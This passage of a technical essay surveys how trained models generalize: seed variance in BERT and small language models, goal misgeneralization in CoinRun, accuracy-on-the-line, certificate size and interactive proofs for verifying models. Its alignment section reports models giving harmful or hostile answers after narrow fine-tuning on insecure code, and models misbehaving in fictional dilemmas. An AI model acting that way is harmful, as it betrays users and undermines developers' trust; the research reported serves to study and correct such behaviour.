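The best-known experiment of this kind is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

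On ordinary held-out examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer to about 93% of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested for *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in training but is not what its users care about. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. It fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on five kinds of sentence pair for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

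| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Evaluation noise is far too small to explain a range of 66 points. A researcher who had trained only one copy could have concluded that BERT handles swapped subjects and objects fairly well, or that it cannot handle them at all. On the passive sentences, by contrast, all 100 copies failed.

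*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later reported that the copies also differ internally, with those that avoided the shortcut and those that used it lying in separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings that all fit the training data well, separated from other basins by settings that fit less well. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the pre-training seed. The copies' ordinary accuracies again differed by no more than one point, and a copy's rank on the ordinary test was almost uncorrelated with its rank on the shortcut test (the correlation was 0.07).

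Training many copies of a model and keeping the one that does best on a stress test works only if good performance on that test carries over to others. D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between different stress tests. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined a related question, using the share of inputs for which it can be proved that a tiny change would not alter the answer. Across models trained with different random seeds, the correlation between this share on one test set and on a second was at least 0.966 for handwritten digits, but as low as 0.31 for images of frost on Mars.

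### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reports a case in which retrained copies of a model all made the same mistake. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The agent in this study played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

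When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as though it had a different goal from the one its designers intended. Getting the coin and running to the end both fit the training levels, and the learner's bias led it to run to the end consistently across training seeds.

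A raw score can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to find out which rule the agent had learned. "Go to the end wall" also fits the training levels, so they made the wall passable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the agent passed through the wall, so two parts of one trained system had generalized differently.

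Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether the designers meant "yellow" or "line", and the training mazes contained no evidence about which they meant.

Small changes to the training levels helped a great deal. When 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agent got the coin far more often in the new conditions, because running to the end of those levels no longer earned the full reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to reach coins placed anywhere. Small changes helped less in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues varied the target's position within a region in one corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until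 that region was quite large.

### Accuracy on the line

The retests of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models were more encouraging, because the models' rankings hardly changed on new photographs. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far this extends in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and compared each model's accuracy on the training distribution with its accuracy on a different one. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, after a standard rescaling of both, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new distribution that the line accounts for.

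| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the 2019 replacement test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | cameras not used in training | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras not used in training | 63 | 0.536 |

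For CIFAR-10, changing the size of a network, the length of training or the number of training examples moved models along the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data, without changing the line. Models usually did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount. The discrepancy bound from the previous section cannot explain this predictability, because it only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be.

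Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Inputs labelled +1 scatter evenly around a point μ, and inputs labelled −1 scatter evenly around −μ, both with spread σ. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and outputs the sign of the total. If its weight vector has length 1, its accuracy is Φ(*z*), where *z* is the total it gives for μ, divided by σ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The new conditions multiply each centre's distance from the origin by α and the spread by γ, and also move each centre some distance in a random direction. The accuracy becomes Φ(α*z*/γ + *r*), where *r* is the effect of the random movement.

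In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any weights chosen beforehand, so *r* is close to zero and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. Every linear classifier therefore falls close to the same line. If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 90% becomes about 82%, 95% becomes 88%, and 99% becomes 95%.

This argument holds only if the direction of the change is unrelated to the model. D'Amour and colleagues broke this condition by aiming a small shift in the inputs at one of several equally accurate networks whose first layers were random. That network's error roughly tripled, while the others were barely affected.

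### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one dataset, models identify tumours in tissue samples. The new samples come from another hospital, with different staining and imaging. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the original hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate on the new ones. The variation remained after averaging each kind of model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not its only cause. Training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

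The type of change matters as well. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real photographs, R² was 0.93. Their simple model predicts this difference, because in that model the accuracies fall on a line only if the scatter around each centre keeps its shape.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found real datasets where models with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse on data from other distributions. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best held-out scores will miss this pattern, because they have already discarded the models that do best in the new conditions.

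*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that fitting wrong labels, when the inputs also contain misleading features, can make models that are more accurate on the training distribution less accurate in new conditions. In one experiment, the colour of handwritten digits was weakly related to their labels, and some training labels were wrong. The new test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Models that did better on the training distribution also did better on the new test when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. On satellite images, stopping training before the network had fitted the wrong labels restored the usual positive relation between the two accuracies.

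Memorized noise can become harmful, as the benign overfitting example suggests. In that example, the weights that stored the noise added only about 0.01 to the squared error, but they would add about 1 if the variance of the weak features were 100 times as large in deployment.

The seed studies and the straight lines can be reconciled. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, and most of what makes a model better at recognizing objects helps on any photographs. D'Amour and colleagues compared models of equal quality, so the line can't predict differences between them. Their ObjectNet results are consistent with both findings, because the ResNet-50 copies differed there by a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. A new collection of everyday photographs differs from the old one in thousands of small ways, whose effects mostly average out. Pixelation, swapped subjects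 and moved coins each change one feature. Training did not settle how much the models should rely on that feature, so they rely on it to very different degrees.

As a rough guide, a strong linear relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy in new conditions is therefore more likely if the change is spread over many features, the models have not fitted noisy labels, and no single feature separates the rules that the training data allow. A builder can confirm the relation only by testing models on labelled examples from the new source. Without such labels, there is still good reason to expect that improving a model on its training distribution will help elsewhere, but the relation doesn't bound the error of any particular model.

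### Language models trained from different seeds

Pre-training a language model many times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small ones. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy on standard tests was stable across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, both of which had sudden jumps in training loss. Answers to individual questions were much less stable. Agreement between models was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance agreement is 25%, as when two models guess evenly among four options, two models give the same answer about 62% of the time.

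Fine-tuning has a similar effect. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports the results of fine-tuning one model with five random seeds on a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was about 85% each time, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point, but any two versions disagreed on about 5% of the questions. These were ordinary test questions, so versions with nearly equal scores differed even before conditions changed.

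There is some evidence that larger models vary less between random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models first become more alike as they learn how common each word is, then diverge sharply as they begin to use context. Later they slowly converge again, faster in larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. But for rare words, the models are further apart at the end of training than at the start. If this pattern holds for much larger models, users should expect the most variation on unusual inputs, which are also the hardest to cover with tests.

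The most detailed study, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), links pre-training to behaviour after fine-tuning. Yang and Park pre-trained 278 small networks on text about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text never gave a city's coordinates, so a network could learn the map only from these relations. The networks differed only in their random seed, and their final training losses were all within 5% of one another.

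Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new examples of the same kind, the median accuracy was 89%. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 networks scored no higher than the range expected by chance.

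Neither pre-training loss nor performance on ordinary questions predicted which networks would do well on mixed questions. Of the 27 networks with the lowest pre-training loss, only 2 were among the 15 best at mixed questions, about as many as a random choice would include. Networks that failed on mixed questions often did as well on ordinary ones as networks that succeeded. The fine-tuning seed affected performance on mixed questions much less than the pre-training seed did.

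The difference lay in the networks' *representations*, the internal numbers a network uses to encode each city. In a separate experiment, Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates to the inner layers, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Supplying the coordinates of the wrong cities had no effect. They also trained two poor networks to copy a good network's representations, which raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Training the same networks to copy the good network's outputs left them at about 7%, even though their outputs then matched the good network's more closely. Copying representations also helped in PolyPythias models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, but only when Yang and Park copied the deeper layers.

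The synthetic task makes the cause unusually clear, but it may exaggerate the effect. In ordinary text, many kinds of sentence provide evidence about where a city is.

### Narrow training and broad behaviour

Developers also fine-tune large language models to behave well, for instance to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. This is often called *alignment training*. The training examples cover only a small share of the situations in which a model will be used, so its behavior in the rest depends on how it generalizes.

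Training a model on a narrow set of examples can change its behavior much more broadly than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. Training on the insecure code did not have this effect when the requests said the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The original examples fit both "write flawed code" and "act against the user", but the added explanation made the second rule fit much worse.

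Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) put older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in fictional dilemmas and measured how often they misbehaved. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, although giving advice is quite unlike being in the dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants the model to act and why.

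A developer who looked only at the test would have considered training on cases similar to it a success. On such cases, "behave well in dilemmas like these" and "behave well" give the same answers, just as "go right" and "go to the coin" led to the same behavior in CoinRun's training levels. The separate audits could reveal the difference because they covered other situations.

Results this good do not seem to be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's overall judgement, not a measured failure rate, but its members can examine the models' internals. It suggests that developers should test a new kind of alignment training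 in situations very unlike the training examples before relying on it.

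## Can enough examples rule out every wrong hypothesis?

A level with the coin in a new place rules out "go right", and a photograph with a yellow pixel rules out "cat XOR pixel". If a tester could add enough examples that every wrong hypothesis in the class failed at least one, any remaining hypothesis would be right on every input, whatever distribution the input came from. When the number of possible inputs is finite, the tester can do this by trying them all. The practical question is whether a much smaller set would be enough.

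### Is checking easier than finding?

Many people expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one. Solving a sudoku takes a while, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP. Most believe that some of these problems have solutions that are hard to find, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition comes from looking only at problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts.

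One commenter on the post objected that a customer who receives a baffling program can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. The commenter compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Another commenter objected that the programmer in the example supplies no proof, and that the customer's job is easy if they demand a proof with each program and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

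One commenter in the thread attributed the difficulty to the words "for all". A verifier has to cover every possible input, and an adversary may have searched for the one that the verifier will miss. That is why writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure. Another commenter, defending the view that checking is easy, replied that once someone points out a security hole, others can usually confirm it quickly, even in entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. But another reader asked how a helper who only points out flaws could give people reason to trust that none remain.

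The two sides mostly defend different claims. A single input can prove that a program has a flaw, but the claim that it has none covers every input and may have no short proof. Likewise, it is easy to check that a model fits a sample, but proving that it is correct on every input can be harder.

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He guessed that the researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about delegating AI safety research to AI systems because Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check. As one example of something hard to check, Wentworth asked whether a refrigerator is the best one for its buyer, since nobody can write down an exact test for that. A commenter replied that this is hard to check because the question is vague, not because the computation is hard. To separate the two problems, we need a task where the right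 answer is never in doubt.

### Certificate size

The *certificate size* of a target rule in a hypothesis class is the smallest number of labelled examples that rule out every other hypothesis in the class. Someone who knows the target may choose the examples. Such a set is a certificate with an error bound of zero, assuming the model being tested belongs to the class.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied this quantity as a measure of how hard a rule is to teach. Their teacher must succeed with any learner that returns a hypothesis fitting the examples, no matter how the learner chooses among the hypotheses that fit.

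Some large classes of hypotheses need very few examples to rule out all but the correct one. Suppose the inputs are points on a 20-by-20 grid, and each hypothesis labels the points inside some upright rectangle "yes" and all others "no". There are 44,100 such rectangles, but six well-chosen examples are always enough to identify one. Any rectangle that fits two "yes" examples at opposite corners of the target must contain the whole target, and four "no" examples, one just outside each side, keep it from extending any further. For boxes in *d* dimensions, Goldman and Kearns prove that 2 + 2*d* examples are enough. A box in 10 dimensions therefore needs only 22, although a grid with 20 positions in each dimension has about 10 trillion points.

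For other classes, the certificate has to include every input. Suppose each input is a list of 20 yes-or-no answers and the target is "always yes". For each of the 1,048,576 inputs, the class also contains a rival hypothesis that outputs "no" on that input and "yes" on all the others. Each example eliminates exactly one rival, so eliminating them all takes 1,048,576 examples.

This class has a VC dimension of only 1, so it is very easy to learn in the PAC sense. A learner that returns "always yes" without seeing any data is wrong on at most one input, whichever rule in the class is correct, so its error is low when inputs are evenly spread. Guaranteeing zero error, however, requires all the examples. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) mentions an infinite class, also of VC dimension 1, in which no hypothesis has a finite certificate.

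Even when a short certificate exists, random testing may not find it. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) considers two rules for comparing a pair of numbers. One returns "yes" if the first number is at least as large as the second, and the other only if it is larger. A single example with two equal numbers separates the rules. But two random 32-bit numbers are equal only about once in 4.3 billion pairs, so by the zero-error rule a tester needs about 13 billion random pairs for a 95% chance of including an equal pair.

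### One extra gate

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows that a target with a small certificate can need an enormous one if the class grows slightly. The main result concerns circuits of *threshold gates*. Each gate multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set level and 0 otherwise.

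The proof is a counting argument:

1. Choose *t* of the *n* input bits. These bits can form 2^*t* patterns, which divide all the possible inputs into 2^*t* separate blocks.
2. For each block, find a rival that agrees with the target everywhere outside the block and gives at least one wrong answer inside it.
3. Any labelled example lies in only one block, so it eliminates at most one rival.
4. A certificate therefore needs at least 2^*t* examples.

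The argument requires the class to contain all of these rivals, and each can be built by adding one gate to the original circuit. Suppose *t* is 3 and the pattern is 1, 0, 1. The extra gate computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ and outputs 1 if the total is at least 2, which happens only for that pattern. Its output goes into the circuit's final gate with a weight large enough to override everything else and fix the answer. On inputs without the pattern, the extra gate outputs 0, so the circuit's answer doesn't change.

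The theorem therefore covers every target that a circuit of *s* gates can compute, provided the circuits may have at least two layers. Any certificate for such a target against circuits of *s* + 1 gates, with no extra layers, contains at least 2^*t* examples for any *t* up to *n*. For *t* = 40, that is about 1.1 trillion examples.

One of their examples shows how sudden the change is. The target outputs "yes" if exactly one input bit is 1 or if all of them are, and two gates can compute it. With 40 input bits, 862 examples distinguish this target from every other function that a two-gate circuit can compute. If the rivals may have three gates, the certificate for the same target must contain all 1.1 trillion possible inputs.

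Threshold gates are powerful because each can read any number of inputs. With gates that read at most two signals, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis need up to 2*t* + 2 extra gates to build a rival, or 82 for a 40-bit pattern, which is still a small addition to a large circuit.

They prove the same bound for an idealized form of the *Transformer*, the type of network behind most chatbots. A Transformer contains *attention heads*, components that select which parts of the input to draw on. If we add one head to the last layer and six numbers to the internal state at each position, the enlarged class contains all 2^*t* rivals. The added head detects the pattern. The added numbers help it do so and carry the result to the output.

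Nobody knows the smallest Transformer that can do a given task, and developers usually build networks with more capacity than the task needs. A tester therefore has little reason to assume that a model belongs to a class too small to contain such rivals. But the theorem is about what a network of a given design could compute, and it doesn't establish how often training produces such a rival.

### Tolerating some mistakes

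Accepting a model that is wrong on a few inputs helps less than one might expect, because a rival can be wrong on at least half of its block. With 40 input bits and *t* = 29, each block contains 2,048 inputs, so each rival makes at least 1,024 mistakes. To guarantee at most 1,000 mistakes, a tester must rule out every rival, which takes at least 2^29, or about 537 million, examples.

A tester who tolerates a fixed percentage of mistakes needs far fewer examples. For a tolerance of 1%, the block argument shows only that a certificate needs at least 32 examples. The finite-class formula gives a sufficient number. But a 1% tolerance still allows mistakes on 11 billion of the 1.1 trillion inputs, possibly including the ones people use most.

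### Trained networks that check addition

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small Transformers to check addition, to see what ordinary training produces. Each network receives two binary numbers and a proposed sum, and should accept only if the sum is right. They trained 150 networks for each of three number lengths, with about 205,000 parameters per network. During training, they also gave the networks the correct digits and carries for each column.

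Each pair of numbers came with its correct sum and every wrong sum that differs from it in a single bit, which makes 12 examples per pair for 10-bit numbers. A network counted as finished only when it made no errors on two fixed sets of examples, one from the training data and one from validation data. For 10-bit numbers, the two sets together contained 480,000 labelled examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis then tested the finished networks on every pair in the quarter of the data they had held out.

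| Length of numbers | Held-out examples | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors among those networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

The faulty networks were rarely wrong. Five errors in 3.1 million examples is about one in 630,000. But they mostly erred on different examples. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks erred on the same held-out example, so a tester would need ten examples to catch them all. For 12-bit numbers, the smallest set that catches all 44 faulty networks has 40 examples.

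Back de Luca and Fountoulakis could choose those ten examples because they had already run the whole test. A tester who draws held-out examples at random needs 3,010,601 of them, or 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten networks. The number is this high largely because one network made a single error, and a 95% chance of finding one particular example requires drawing 95% of the set. A 95% chance of catching a network with five errors requires about 1.4 million examples.

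A narrower search used only the correct sums and the wrong sums with an error in one of the three highest bits. This cut the 10-bit test set to a third of its size and kept 90% of the cases where some network had erred. For 12-bit numbers it kept 80%, but one faulty network made no errors in the smaller set, so sampling from that set could never expose it.

These results are a much milder version of the theorem. The proof constructs 1,024 rivals from the patterns of one 10-bit number, whereas training produced ten faulty networks, and the other 140 passed the entire held-out test. Passing doesn't certify those 140, because the test covered a quarter of the pairs and only the near-miss sums, out of about 2.1 billion possible combinations of two 10-bit numbers and a proposed sum.

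### Choosing examples adaptively

A tester could choose each example after seeing the results of earlier ones. One kind of question in Dana Angluin's 1980s work on *exact learning* is the *membership query*, in which the learner picks an input and asks for its correct label. Goldman and Kearns observed that a learner needs at least as many of these queries as the certificate size to identify the target, because any set of answers that singles out the target is itself a certificate. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) describes a related measure that characterizes how many such queries a learner needs and also allows for targets outside the class.

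In an *equivalence query*, the learner submits a complete hypothesis, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies an input on which it is wrong. Such queries are far more powerful than examples, and in the "always yes" class, one can replace a million examples. But to confirm a hypothesis, the teacher must already know that no counterexample exists, which is what the tester wanted to establish.

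Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that a trusted verifier could supply counterexamples. As with any targeted search for failures, counterexamples could still exist even if the verifier found none.

A more modest aim is to certify one answer at a time, as *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) does. In the rectangle class, two "yes" examples at opposite corners certify the answer for every point between them. Certifying one answer at a time doesn't help in the "always yes" class, because the only way to certify a "yes" there is to look up the correct label for that same input.

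### Looking at intermediate steps

Addition by hand goes column by column, and each column involves two digits and a carry. In binary, there are only eight combinations of these. If a model applied one fixed rule to every column, eight examples would certify it for numbers of any length. But the tester would first have to show that the model works this way, which requires evidence about its internals as well as its answers.

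Training on intermediate steps makes models more reliable but does not guarantee exactness. György and colleagues trained a small Transformer on logic puzzles, with and without written reasoning. The version that wrote out its steps did much better on puzzles like those in training and on puzzles from a different generator, where its accuracy was 99.9%. They still count this as a failure to learn the rule exactly. The addition networks had also learned from correct carries, and some still made mistakes.

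### Does training avoid the worst rivals?

Certificate size is defined for a learner that might return any hypothesis that fits the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) treats this as a limitation of the classical theory. A tester who knows more about the learner may need fewer examples. György and colleagues describe a learner that separates two kinds of input with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples of each kind. If the target rule also has a flat boundary and takes *d* input bits, some set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples makes this learner return exactly the right rule. For 64 bits, that is at most 130 examples. György and colleagues expect the same examples to work very poorly for a neural network.

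Neural networks can also have guarantees of this kind, under strong assumptions. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that 40 training examples are enough for a system to learn, with high probability, to add all of the roughly one million pairs of 10-bit numbers correctly. Each example shows one small step, such as adding two bits or passing on a carry, and a special encoding keeps the steps from interfering with one another. The trained system applies these steps repeatedly and rounds its output each time.

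The proof covers the average output of many infinitely wide two-layer networks. It also requires someone to break the algorithm into steps before training, and anyone who can do that could write an ordinary program for addition instead. The result shows that exact learning is possible, but it doesn't offer a way to certify a model whose task nobody knows how to program.

Ordinary training can also produce a wrong rule that fits the data. The rules "at least as large" and "larger" turn into each other if we swap the two numbers and reverse the answers. György and colleagues point out that standard training of simple networks does not favor either input position or either label. If the training data are random pairs that happen to include no equal numbers, such a network is therefore no more likely to learn one rule than the other. For 32-bit numbers, they prove that it fails to learn the right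 rule at least a quarter of the time unless it sees more than about two billion random examples. A developer can avoid this by adding equal pairs to the training data, but must first realize that the two rules differ on those pairs.

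## Can a proof establish what examples cannot?

The addition networks that passed every held-out test may still be wrong on other inputs. A proof can settle questions that no amount of testing can. For example, the square of any odd number is odd because (2*k* + 1)² equals 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1 for every integer *k*.

Researchers have proved very different kinds of statements about learned models, and some have little to do with how a model behaves on new inputs.

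| Kind of proof | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive PAC verification | The model's error is close to the lowest in its class under D | Error under any other distribution |
| Proof of training | Someone ran a stated procedure on a stated dataset | Whether the resulting model is any good |
| Formal verification | A written property holds for every input in a stated region | Whether the property is what users want, and what happens outside the region |
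| Compact proof | Accuracy on a stated set of inputs is at least a certain figure | Accuracy on other inputs |

### Checking an untrusted trainer's work

Suppose the animal shelter pays a company to train its model. The company has far more data than the shelter, but the shelter doesn't trust the company. The shelter can test the model on fresh photographs and find that it gets about 15% wrong. But the shelter can't tell from this whether the company did a good job, because the best hypothesis in the class might have an error of 14% or of 2%.

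Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study this situation. In an *interactive proof*, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier who doesn't trust it. Here, the prover is the company and the verifier is the shelter. In the simplest version, both have labelled examples from D. At the end, the shelter either accepts a hypothesis or rejects. A class is *PAC verifiable* if some protocol meets two conditions for every D, every margin ε and every allowed chance of failure δ:

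- *Completeness*: if the company follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shelter accepts a hypothesis whose true error is within ε of the lowest in the class.
- *Soundness*: whatever the company does, even with unlimited computing power, the shelter has at most a δ chance of accepting a hypothesis with a higher error than that.

If the class contains a perfect rule, the lowest error is zero, so an ordinary held-out test is enough. Agnostic learning is harder because the lowest error is unknown, so the company has to prove that no hypothesis in the class does much better than the one it is selling.

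In one protocol, Goldwasser and colleagues use a *certificate of loss* to prove that every rule in a class has at least a certain error. For example, the class might contain the rules "dog if the animal weighs at least *t* kilograms", for every value of *t*. If 15% of the shelter's animals are dogs under 4 kg and another 15% are cats over 5 kg, a rule with *t* below 4 gets all those cats wrong, and a rule with *t* of 4 or more gets all those dogs wrong. Every rule in the class therefore has an error of at least 15%. The company only needs to send the two weights and the 15% figure, and the shelter can check them on its own animals.

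A single threshold is easy to learn, so the shelter gains nothing by delegating the work. The protocol is useful when there are many thresholds. Suppose the model has a separate threshold for each of *d* regions of the country, so the class has VC dimension *d*.

1. The company learns *d* thresholds whose overall error is close to the lowest possible.
2. For each region, it finds a pair of weights like 4 kg and 5 kg and works out what share of all animals are light dogs or heavy cats by that standard. It then adds up the errors these groups make unavoidable. Call the total ℓ.
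3. It sends the shelter the model and the list of weights and shares.
4. The shelter estimates the model's error on fresh examples, and rejects if it is clearly more than 2ℓ.
5. The shelter tests whether its own examples fall into the listed groups as often as the company claims, and rejects if they don't.

The factor of two in step 4 is needed because the best certificate may prove a lower bound of only half the true minimum. The protocol therefore guarantees an error of at most twice the lowest in the class plus ε, which is weaker than the guarantee in the definition above.

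Step 5 reduces the number of examples needed. Estimating each group's share separately would take a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*, but the shelter only has to find out whether the list as a whole is badly wrong, which takes a number proportional to about √*d*. The reason resembles the birthday problem. If 10,000 groups are equally common, a sample of a few hundred animals will include a predictable number of pairs from the same group. If some groups are much more common than the company claims, the sample will include more such pairs, even though most groups never appear in it.

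### How much data verification saves

The number of examples that protocol needs also grows in proportion to 1/ε⁶. With a margin of 10%, 1/ε⁶ is a million, so the protocol needs fewer examples than learning only when *d* is in the billions. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) gives a better protocol for rules that output "yes" when a number lies in any of *d* intervals. The company divides the number line into about *d*/ε equally likely cells and reports how the labels are distributed over them. The shelter tests this summary with about √*d* examples. The summary contains enough information to find a nearly optimal set of intervals, which removes the factor of two.

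Ignoring constants and the confidence term, 10,000 intervals and a margin of 10% give these figures:

| Who needs the data | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| A shelter that learns the rule by itself | 1 million |
| A shelter that verifies the company's rule | 32,000 |
| An honest company that has to prove its rule | 1 trillion |

The company needs a million times as much data to prove its result as it would need to learn the rule, so the arrangement makes sense only if data cost it almost nothing.

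Mutreja and Shafer also prove that the saving is never more than quadratic. For any class with VC dimension *d*, the verifier needs at least about √*d*/ε² examples, even if the prover knows everything about D. For a VC dimension of one billion and a margin of one percentage point, that is roughly 300 million examples. A held-out test needs about 18,000 examples to measure a model's error to within one point, whatever the class. The verifier needs the rest only to establish how the model compares with the best hypothesis in the class, which many users don't need to know.

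For some classes, a prover can barely reduce the number of examples the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every hypothesis outputs "no" on exactly half of about *d*² possible inputs. Suppose the correct answer is always "yes". The best hypothesis is then the one whose "no" inputs turn up least often, so the verifier has to learn which inputs are common. This takes about *d* examples, nearly as many as learning does, however helpful the prover is. The result covers only protocols in which the verifier must end up with a hypothesis from the class.

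A prover can also save the verifier from needing a more powerful kind of data. Some rules depend on whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. Researchers believe that finding those bits from random examples with noisy labels is infeasible, but it is easy for a learner that can request the label of any input it chooses. In another of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols, only the company can make such requests. The shelter sends the company a list of inputs to look up, including some whose labels it already knows from its own random examples. The company can't tell which ones those are, so it risks being caught if it lies.

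Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) improved on this in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*. For the class of rules that depend on at most *k* input bits, their verifier needs about 2^*k* random examples, however long the input is. They also showed that the problem becomes trivial if the honest prover has unlimited computing power and the correct label is a fixed function of the input. If the inputs are evenly spread, for instance, the prover could send a table with the label of every possible input, and the verifier could detect a table with many errors by checking a few random examples. Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound still holds because it uses partly random labels, which no table can predict.

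No one has proved that the methods used to train most large networks find anything near the best hypothesis in the class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define verification relative to a particular algorithm, where the accepted model must do about as well as that algorithm does on average. They give a protocol for algorithms that use the data only through certain kinds of averages.

All of these guarantees compare error rates under D. An honest company could therefore sell either "cat" or "cat XOR pixel" to a shelter with a red-pixel camera, and the protocol would correctly accept either one.

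### Proofs that training followed a stated procedure

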